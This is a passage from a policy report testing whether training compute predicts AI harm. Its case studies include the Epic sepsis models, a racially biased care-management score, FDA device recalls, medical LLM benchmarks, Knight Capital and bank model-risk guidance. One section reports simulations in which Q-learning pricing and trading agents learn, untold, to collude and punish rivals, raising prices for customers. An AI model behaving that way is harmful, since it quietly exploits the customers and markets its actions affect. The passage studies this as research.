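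In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test by outsiders on patients the developer hadn't used. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%), although it sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Of the roughly 6,900 hospitalisations with alerts, 843 involved sepsis, or about one in eight.

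The model's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Results at other hospitals varied widely, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations.

Epic had reported a substantially better figure. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the Michigan team objected to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. The team didn't think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. More training on the same codes would have made the model better at predicting billing without correcting the definition of sepsis.

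Doctors often recognise sepsis without help, so the harm was probably smaller than the model's 67% miss rate indicates. But the model also added little protection, since only 7% of all sepsis cases were ones that it flagged and doctors had missed.

#### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems while the old version ran silently in the background. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

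If the estimates in the table are about right, the second version took ten times as much compute and made fewer errors. This fits the idea that harm per use can fall as compute rises. However, Epic also addressed criticisms of its method, including its use of antibiotic orders as a predictor (a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection). It also let each hospital tune the model to its own past patients. Either change could explain the improvement.

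The same version also performed very differently from one hospital to another. Its AUC was 0.82 in Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients, with no change in the model's training compute.

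The number of false alarms also depends on the hospital. In Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 encounters in the study involved sepsis. At the cut-off of 14, the model flagged about 25 of these and 163 (17%) of the other 959, so about 13% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. In Cleveland, it flagged about 11 true cases and 40 false ones per 1,000, so about a fifth of its alerts were correct. Staff who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the alerts.

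By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

### The care-management score

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. They use commercial risk scores to choose the patients. Tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates.

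*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the score's inputs and outputs and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, access that outsiders rarely get. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

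The score predicted healthcare costs, and its users treated high cost as a sign of poor health. But Black patients had less access to care, so insurers spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients but cost only 12% more. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

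The researchers measured the effect by simulating a fairer selection. They repeatedly replaced a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation covers one hospital and doesn't estimate how much illness the extra care would have prevented.

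Training the same model to predict illness instead of cost would take about the same amount of compute, so a regulator who saw only the compute figure could not tell the two versions apart.

### Which AI devices companies recall

These two studies each cover one product, while recall records cover hundreds. In American law, a recall is a company's removal or correction of a product that violates Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. It can be just a software fix, and it doesn't mean that a patient was harmed.

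*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). About 43% of the events came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that the FDA cleared by the same route. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events.

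Two features were associated with recalls after the researchers adjusted for medical specialty and clearance period. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for nearly 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push them to launch too quickly. Wider use could also explain much of the gap, because a more widely used device has more users who might notice a fault, and the analysis didn't adjust for sales.

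*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a different dataset of 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but most of that difference disappeared after adjustment for other features. The paper highlights devices with missing study information, whose recall rate was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. The evidence on clinical validation is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the paper's summary implies.

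The strongest predictor of recall in that study was whether the software came as part of a physical device. Recall rates were 12.1% for software in physical devices and 2.1% for standalone software, with an adjusted ratio of 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66). Physical devices have cables, sensors and batteries that can fail, so some of these recalls may have been unrelated to AI.

The official causes of recalls don't show whether the trained model was at fault. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorts 162 recalls by the cause on record. Software design accounted for 42%, compared with 7% for cleared devices in general. No category refers to the trained model, so a wrong prediction and a bug in the display could both appear as software design. For another 23%, the company was still investigating.

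#### Compute as a possible predictor

None of these three studies tested training compute or model size. Ren, Zheng and colleagues considered more than 30 variables, including the maker's home region and the image file format, but their data, taken from public FDA documents and safety reports, contained no compute figures.

Even with those figures, 43 recalled devices would be too few to reveal a modest effect. Suppose researchers split the devices into two equal groups, with more and less compute. A standard formula gives the number of recalled devices they need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

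Number needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln h)²

Here h is the ratio between the two groups' recall rates, and ln is the natural logarithm. With 43 recalled devices, h must be about 2.35 for the study to have a good chance of detecting a difference. The study would probably miss a recall rate that was 50% higher among high-compute devices than among the others, and could easily miss one that was 50% lower. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology and may have used fairly similar amounts of compute, which would make any relationship even harder to detect.

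### Small, specialised and large language models

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can give the same medical questions to models trained with very different amounts of compute. The results are mixed, even among models from the same developer.

*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) tests how well models act as general practitioners, who must decide whom to treat and whom to refer. The Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters failed to refer almost twice as many high-risk patients as the 7-billion version. The 72-billion model missed 54.7% of them, although it took about ten times as much compute to train as the 7-billion model. A model could miss nobody by referring everyone, but the benchmark also measured cost. The three largest open models it covered were not consistently cheaper or safer than models less than a tenth of their size.

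By contrast, *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in longer conversations in Japanese, found that larger models had higher average safety scores in all five model series it examined. Developers usually give every model in a series similar safety training, and larger models may learn more from it. Referral requires a different kind of judgement, weighing an uncertain danger against the downsides of acting. More compute may therefore improve the kind of safety this benchmark tests without improving referral decisions.

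Results for specialised medical models are inconsistent too. In *JMedEthicBench*, they were less safe and less helpful than general models of similar size, possibly because training on medical texts had weakened their earlier safety training. But in *Truth, Trust, and Trouble* (2025), a medical model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.90 for harmlessness on 210 sensitive questions, compared with 0.81 for a general model of the same size and 0.92 for a medical model with 13 billion parameters. If the scores are shares of questions, the gap between the two medical models is within the margin of error. The smaller medical model had received safety tuning, which may matter more than whether a model is specialised.

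#### The effect of the surrounding product

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared 34 models on 200 radiology questions under six conditions. The models answered from memory in one condition, while in others they searched for documents, received very long texts or had more computation at the time of use. When they received a short, correct summary of the evidence written by clinicians, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. No other condition improved safety as much. The conditions explained more of the variation in every safety measure than model family did.

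Clinicians can't write a summary for every question, so that improvement is an upper limit on what to expect in practice. The comparison is also between model families, not amounts of compute. Even so, giving a model better evidence cut dangerous errors by more than three-quarters without additional training compute.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) found a similar advantage for finished products. It tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources, using 1,100 tasks from consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The clinical tools did better than the general models. Across all the systems, following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. The clinical tools may have been built on large general models, so their better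 results aren't evidence that small models are safer.

These benchmarks don't support a general rule that more compute lowers harm per use in medicine. They also measure harm imperfectly, because they use written cases and, in practice, a doctor might reject bad advice. Automated scoring could make the measurements less reliable. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites work by Nasser in which language models acting as judges had an agreement score of about 0.04, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If models that grade medical answers disagree as much, a safety score could depend heavily on which model grades them.

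### How the FDA sorts medical devices

The FDA classifies medical devices as Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) or Class III (high risk). A device's class depends mainly on the maker's stated intended use and on what could go wrong. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The process doesn't require a prospective trial in people. Class III devices usually need stronger clinical evidence.

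The FDA also considers a device's technology, but it does not use training compute to assign device classes. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the agency explains that general-purpose foundation models are typically not medical devices themselves. If a company builds a diagnostic chatbot on one, the FDA regulates the chatbot.

#### The two axes of risk

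In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments on it until 19 October. The agency says the paper is not guidance and changes no policy.

The paper suggests judging each function of a device on two axes. One runs from giving neutral information, through directing someone to act, to acting under supervision and finally acting alone. The other is how bad the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, lists some of the FDA's examples:

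| | Less severe consequences | More severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Suggests a cream for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A function can also move up the scale if its users can't check the answer, for example, when a patient gets advice without a doctor involved. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the advice less directive.

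Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm, which medical device makers already assess under an international standard. The axes also resemble e and s in the earlier formula for expected harm. The more independently a device acts, the more likely an error is to reach a patient, which raises e, and worse consequences raise s. Neither axis covers N, the number of uses, so a tool would get the same rating whether one clinic used it or a thousand did.

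The consequences of a rating are also unclear. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how the grid relates to Classes I to III, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

#### Testing the finished device

The FDA would assess the product as its maker intends people to use it, "not the foundation model standing alone". Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the reasons, including the model's instructions, the documents it can search, its safeguards and its user interface. The radiology experiment supports this approach because the same models made far fewer dangerous errors when they had better evidence.

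Makers would first run standard tests of safety, clinical skill and reliability across different patients and conditions. One test would penalise a device for sending either too few or too many people to emergency care, so that a model couldn't appear safe just by referring everyone. Makers would then confirm the results in realistic use, for example by running the device on live cases while hiding its answers from staff.

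The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, because early trials are expensive and can't reveal every later failure. Lee and colleagues would instead require prospective testing, or let clearances expire if the maker doesn't confirm that the device works. The recall studies give some reason for caution about relying on monitoring, because it could replace some early testing only if it reliably found faults, and the current recall system is not good evidence that it would.

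### What a compute figure could add to the FDA's file

Companies that build on someone else's model often know little about that model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes a proposed solution, a voluntary "master file" in which the model's developer would give the FDA confidential information. Device makers with permission could refer to the file without seeing it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show its own product is safe.

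According to Innolitics, the FDA's list of possible contents includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare and a commitment to give notice of updates. The list doesn't include training compute.

A compute figure would be almost useless for ranking the risks of devices that share a model. A chatbot that explains test results and one that adjusts insulin doses could have the same figure in their files but pose very different risks.

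Training compute might be more useful as a sign that a model has changed. The FDA is asking how device makers should detect changes to another company's model, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A model's cumulative training compute rises whenever its developer trains it further, so a higher total would show that the model is no longer the one the device maker tested.

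Small updates barely affect a model's total training compute. Training on the billion tokens of clinical notes in the earlier example would add only about 0.01% to the original model's compute, far less than the 30% error that the European Commission allows in compute estimates. Yet that training is enough to change how a model answers medical questions. A developer can also change a model's behaviour without any training, by rewriting its standing instructions, adding a filter or compressing it to run more cheaply.

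A digital fingerprint of the parameter file would detect any change to the parameters, and a version log could record the other details of each update. The training compute listed in the log could then indicate the update's scale. If an update used 10^18 FLOP, the device maker might repeat a few key tests, and if it used 10^24, the maker would have good reason to repeat every test. The smaller update would still need some testing, because even brief training on bad data can do serious damage.

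The FDA could also use the figure to check whether the model exceeds a compute threshold in another law. If it does, its developer may already have to publish safety information or report incidents, and reviewers could ask for those documents. But a voluntary file helps only if developers submit one, and the FDA acknowledges that they have limited incentive to disclose.

### Gaps in the record

Many faults probably never reach the official databases. Ren, Zheng and colleagues searched American reports of device problems and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no match for 826 of their 903 devices. Those 826 included 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Differences in product names may explain some of the missing matches, but hospitals and companies also likely don't report many problems. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies didn't label as recalls.

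Some failures also go unreported because users cannot see them. A nurse can notice a frozen screen, but nobody treating a single patient could have seen that the care-management score underestimated illness in Black patients. The pattern was visible only across tens of thousands of records.

Good clinical studies are also scarce. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found clinical performance studies for only 13 of the 43 recalled devices, and only four of those gave details of the study design. The 2026 sepsis validation was large and prospective, but it didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives. Its definition of sepsis also required doctors to have ordered tests and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis went unrecognised and untreated were counted as not having it.

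Generative AI has hardly any record of use in regulated medical devices. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses it in a regulated way, while Innolitics cites the FDA's December 2025 clearance of a product with a language model. Both could be right if that product is not yet on sale. Either way, the evidence on language models in medicine comes mainly from tests.

To test whether training compute predicts harm in medicine, researchers would need compute figures for several hundred devices, and most of those figures are unpublished. They would also need to know how many patients each device had assessed, because a widely used device could look more dangerous than a rarely used one simply because it had assessed more patients.

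## Financial AI in use and what its failures show

Failures in finance are often easier to measure than failures in medicine, because a bad trade has a time and a price. Bank supervisors were ranking models by their potential for damage long before anyone proposed a compute threshold. One of the most expensive failures on record came from a program that involved no training.

### Failures in ordinary software

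Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software placed millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how it happened.

Knight's router took each customer order and split it into smaller orders for the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 the firm installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

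When trading began, the eighth server read the flag, ran Power Peg and kept sending orders for customers whose requests it had already filled. Within 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those run Power Peg too. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at the wrong prices.

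The router didn't learn from data, so its training compute was zero, and the case is evidence about automation in general more than about AI. The mistake was so costly because the router was fast and had direct access to the market, and there was no automatic limit. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop new orders. Knight also had warnings. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg, and ten months earlier the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when it left test data in a live system.

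The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, and the SEC fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight broke a rule that requires brokers with direct market access to have controls against erroneous orders. The rule applies whatever software they use, so it covered a program that no compute threshold could cover.

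Credit scoring has failed in a similar way. For about three weeks in spring 2022, a coding error on an old server caused the American credit bureau Equifax to send lenders some miscalculated scores. Equifax later said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more. A shift of that size can raise the interest rate on a loan or turn an approval into a refusal. The error occurred while the system was calculating scores, after any training, so it would not have changed the scoring model's training compute.

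A score can also discriminate while working as its designers intended, as the hospital care-management score did. A lender can make the same kind of mistake by choosing a target or variable that reflects past unequal treatment.

### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Each of these failures began with a mistake inside one company. Simulations show that harm can also come from several programs that each work well. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tests whether simple learning programs compete when they set prices in an artificial market.

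In the basic version, two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every period, each firm picks one of 15 prices, and customers buy from either firm or from neither, depending on the prices. With the paper's values, the firms would charge about 1.47 if they competed normally and about 1.92 if they acted as a single monopolist.

Each firm's program remembers only the two prices from the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs, and for each pair the program has a row of 15 numbers, one for each price it could charge next. Each number is an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. The whole program is therefore a table of 3,375 numbers and a rule for updating them, called Q-learning. In each period, the program does the following:

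1. It finds the row for the last two prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest number in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random. The chance of a random price is e^(−βt), which shrinks as the number of periods, t, grows.
3. It records its profit, π, and sees what the rival charged.
4. It updates one number in the table, the one for the price it has just charged.

The update is:

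new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the old situation, a is the price the firm charged, and s′ is the new situation. The last term, the highest number in the new row, is the program's estimate of its future profit. The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose the old estimate is 5.00, the profit is 0.30 and the highest number in the new row is 5.20. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04.

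Learning is slow because each update changes only one number and the rival is changing its behaviour at the same time. With β at 10^−5, the midpoint of the settings that the researchers tried, a program still picks 37% of its prices at random after 100,000 periods. The two programs settled after about 850,000 periods on average, when random choices had almost stopped.

#### What the programs learned

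Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0 is normal competition and 1 is a perfect monopoly. They tested 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 runs for each, and the average for each combination fell between 0.70 and 0.90. With the paper's values, those profits are 36% to 46% above the competitive level.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs that learn badly might keep prices high only because they haven't learned that a cut would be profitable. Economists define collusion as keeping prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts them, and the programs did learn to do this. When one cut its price, the other responded with a temporary price war, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The researchers also greatly reduced δ, the weight the programs gave to future profits, which should weaken the threat of a price war. At δ = 0.35, the profit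 measure fell from above 0.80 to 0.16, and about 0.12 of the remaining 0.16 could come from rounding prices to the nearest of the 15 options. In the setting they studied most closely, each program had found a best response to the other in about half of the runs, and the average loss from imperfect responses was 0.2%.

The programs learned to collude without being told to, although they couldn't communicate and began with no knowledge of the market. Collusion was weaker with more firms but still substantial with three or four.

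One run takes very little computation. If the two programs together need about 100 operations per period, 850,000 periods take roughly 10^8 operations. That is about a thirtieth of the total for the hospital risk score, which a laptop can fit in a second.

The harm comes from the two programs interacting, so even an exact compute figure would not measure it. A single program facing a rival with a fixed price would just look for its own most profitable price. The earlier formula for expected harm, which adds malicious uses and harmful mistakes, also leaves out this case, because nobody misuses the programs and both work well for their owners. To find the problem, a regulator would need to know how many competitors use learning programs and what happens to prices after one of them undercuts the rest.

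#### Objections about realism

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares their million or so steps with the German petrol market, where prices change about once an hour. At that pace, a million steps would take 114 years. More advanced algorithms in the same artificial market can learn to collude much faster, though only in some runs. Time is also less of an obstacle in finance, where a program that updates its price once a second would go through 850,000 periods in about 36 trading days. However, a real market is unlikely to stay unchanged for that long.

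Firms might not use such programs at all. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the research, finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in pricing. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) says that Q-learning needs carefully calibrated settings to produce lasting collusion, and that simpler methods work better in practice. Many firms estimate a demand curve from their own past prices and sales, then choose the price that looks best.

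These simpler methods can also raise prices, without punishment or even memory. If two firms happen to raise their prices together, each loses few customers because its rival has become more expensive too. A firm whose model ignores the rival will then underestimate how much its customers care about price, and charge more. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize* finds that this can happen over a fairly wide range of starting conditions, particularly when the firms' early prices are close together. The doubts about Q-learning therefore suggest that deliberate-looking collusion is less likely in practice, but high prices remain a risk with programs that need even less computation.

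Researchers also disagree about why the original programs kept prices high. Abada and Lambin blame poor exploration (the programs stopped trying new prices too early) rather than sophistication. The review cites later work by Abada and colleagues in which programs that explored enough did not collude. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning programs lock in high prices once they stop experimenting. But Calvano and colleagues found the largest profits when exploration was extensive, so more learning doesn't reliably raise or lower prices.

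*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against equating high algorithmic prices with collusion. The difference matters to a competition lawyer, who must decide whether anyone broke the law, but customers pay the higher price in both cases.

*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that Hettich replaced the table of numbers with a neural network, which uses considerably more compute, and got results similar to those of Calvano and colleagues. If compute drove the effect, the neural network should have produced noticeably higher prices.

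There is less evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose gradually after pricing software became widely available, which is consistent with the software learning over time. They used pricing patterns to infer which stations had adopted the software, because companies rarely disclose this.

#### Trading agents

Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied collusion in financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their programs also use Q-learning, here to decide how much of an asset to buy or sell when they have private information about its value. If the programs competed, they would trade aggressively on that information, and the price would quickly reflect it. Instead, they learn to trade less aggressively, which raises their joint profits and leaves the price less accurate.

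The programs reach this result in two ways. When there is little random trading by others, a program can detect from the price that a rival has traded too aggressively and can punish it, much as in the pricing experiment. When there is a lot of random trading, no program can detect this, but aggressive trades sometimes lose money through bad luck, and the programs wrongly learn to avoid them. If they all learn in the same flawed way, they all trade less aggressively. This second route depends on a shared weakness, so a more capable learner might avoid it.

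The simulation doesn't describe how large firms trade with AI today. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on Financial Times reporting, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to make trading decisions on its own. But ordinary trading software has placed orders without human approval for decades, as Knight's router did. A Q-learning program is closer in size to that software than to a language model.

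### What British firms report

Surveys give a rough idea of how much of the financial industry runs on large models and how much on small ones. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regularly survey British financial firms about their AI. The most detailed breakdown is in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), based on responses from 118 firms.

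Gradient boosting, the method behind the second Epic sepsis model, was the most common type of model, accounting for 32% of all uses. Models based on transformers, the design behind modern language models, made up 10%. Gradient boosting takes little compute to train. A credit model with 500 trees of six levels, trained on 100 facts about each of a million past loans, would take about 3 × 10^11 operations. Large models built specially for finance, such as BloombergGPT, are unusual.

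The firms also rated the materiality of each use, meaning how much it matters to their business. The definition includes measures of size, such as the value at stake and the number of customers, and the model's importance to decisions and to the firm's solvency. Firms gave separate ratings for foundation models, which made up 17% of all uses, so the ratings for all other uses can be calculated.

| Materiality | All uses | Foundation models | Everything else (calculated) |
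|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62% | 71% | 60% |
| Medium | 22% | 17% | 23% |
| High | 16% | 12% | 17% |

Uses of foundation models were slightly less likely than uses of other models to be rated highly material, and about 87% of the highly material uses ran on other models. If being a foundation model is treated as a proxy for high training compute, the correlation between high compute and high materiality was about −0.05, which is close to zero. However, the firms rated their own uses, and each use counts once however many customers it affects.

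This picture may already be out of date. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the main results of the next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, and generative AI accounted for 56% of the systems they reported. The regulators advise against comparing the two surveys directly because they had different respondents and somewhat different scopes, but the change in respondents alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

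Many of the new systems seem to have modest roles. Operations and IT was the largest area of use. Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Firms have therefore adopted generative AI faster than they have become willing to let it act alone, and counting large models would overstate how far important decisions depend on them.

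### How American supervisors rank models

American bank supervisors have a similar idea of materiality, and in April 2026 they made it central to their guidance. The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) jointly with two other agencies, replacing the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The new guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

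SR 26-2 separates a model's materiality from its inherent risk. Materiality combines two things:

- **Exposure** is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions. A bank can often measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects.
- **Purpose** is what the model is for. A model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally ranks higher than one that doesn't.

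A model's inherent risk depends on factors such as its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. Its overall risk also takes materiality into account. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model and watch for changes. Highly material models need much more thorough testing and independent review.

The guidance doesn't mention training compute, which can be a poor guide to how material a model is. Suppose a bank uses a regression trained with 10^11 operations to help approve $40 billion of mortgages, and a neural network trained with 10^18 operations to forecast branch visits. The regression is far more material, although the network took ten million times as much compute. The guidance also notes that similar models can present different risks at different banks, and that an accurate model can be very risky if staff use it for the wrong purpose.

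Complexity is the factor in the guidance most closely related to compute, and a model with more parameters can be harder to check. Some British firms count parameters when they assess how complex their AI is, according to the 2024 survey. But complexity is only one part of inherent risk, and a bank can use a lot of compute to train a fairly simple model on a large dataset.

Materiality also has a weakness, because the guidance describes risk mostly from the bank's side. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and gives examples such as losses and errors in financial statements. A scoring model could treat applicants unfairly and still count as immaterial because its loan portfolio is small. Other laws deal with discrimination in lending, but a bank that relied on materiality alone might check such a model least carefully. In the European Union, credit scoring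 will count as high-risk whatever the size of the portfolio.

#### What the guidance leaves out

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must decide how to control such systems under their general risk management. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask the industry how it uses these systems. For now, American banks have no specific guidance for most of the models that took the most compute to train.

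The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so it probably would not have covered Knight's router even if Knight had been a bank.

The new guidance is looser in other ways. Orrick notes that SR 11-7 was meant for banks with assets of $1 billion or more, and that the agencies withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models at the same time. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow SR 26-2. Materiality is a much better basis than compute for ranking a bank's models, but American supervisors no longer insist that banks use it.

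### Dependence on shared models and cloud providers

Banks normally assess models one at a time, but under SR 26-2 they should also consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. This kind of risk can also arise between banks, and a measure related to compute is most useful there. Training a leading general-purpose model costs so much that only a few companies can do it. If hundreds of banks build on those few models, one fault could affect many of them on the same day.

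When lenders share a credit model, one fault can affect all of them at once. If 100 lenders each used their own model, and each model had an independent 1% chance of a serious fault in any month, an average of one lender would have a fault each month. The chance of ten or more having one in the same month would be less than one in ten million. If all 100 used the same model, with the same 1% chance of a fault, the average would still be one lender a month, but all 100 would fail together about once every eight years. Customers would then be unable to turn to an unaffected lender.

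Total training compute moves in the opposite direction in this example, because a shared model needs one training run instead of the hundred needed for separate models.

British firms seem to be relying more on the same suppliers. In the 2024 survey, the three most common model providers made up 44% of those named, up from 18% in 2022. The top three cloud providers made up 73%, and in 2026 they made up 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. These figures count suppliers' names and contracts, so a bank that rents some storage may count as much as one that runs its payment system on the same cloud.

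In 2026, outside suppliers provided 39% of AI systems but 53% of those that firms rated highly material, according to DIGIT. An externally supplied system was therefore about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to be highly material, whereas in 2024 the two were almost equally likely to be. Firms may also know little about the systems they buy, since only 24% reported a deep understanding of them and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, as 凤凰网 reports.

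Insurance Business' *Generative AI poses governance dilemma for financial services, new report warns* describes how outsourcing decisions that make sense for each firm can create "collective points of failure". Each bank has little reason to avoid the supplier that everyone else uses, and it may not know who else uses it. Trading programs that rely on the same model pose a further danger, because they may respond to news in the same way and all sell at once.

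#### What compute could contribute

A high training-compute threshold gives a supervisor a short list of models on which many banks might depend, which is a useful starting point, particularly while generative AI remains outside the American guidance. But the list would include large models that no bank uses and omit small systems that nearly every lender relies on. For example, the model behind a credit score can be small enough to train on a laptop, yet Equifax's scores reached many lenders at once.

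Cloud concentration has even less to do with training compute. A bank may run a tiny regression and a huge language model in the same data centre, and an outage would stop both. The three largest cloud providers matter to financial stability because banks rely every day on software hosted there, including a lot that involves no AI.

In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, looked at how to monitor these risks. It treated dependence on a few suppliers as a central concern and used generative AI as its case study. It asked how critical a service is, how concentrated its suppliers are and how easily a firm could replace them. A supervisor could collect much of this by asking every bank to name the base model and cloud provider behind each highly material system, and to say how long switching would take. Counting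 how often each name appears would show where a single fault could spread furthest, whether the system is a language model or a credit score.

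## What compute thresholds in force have caught and missed

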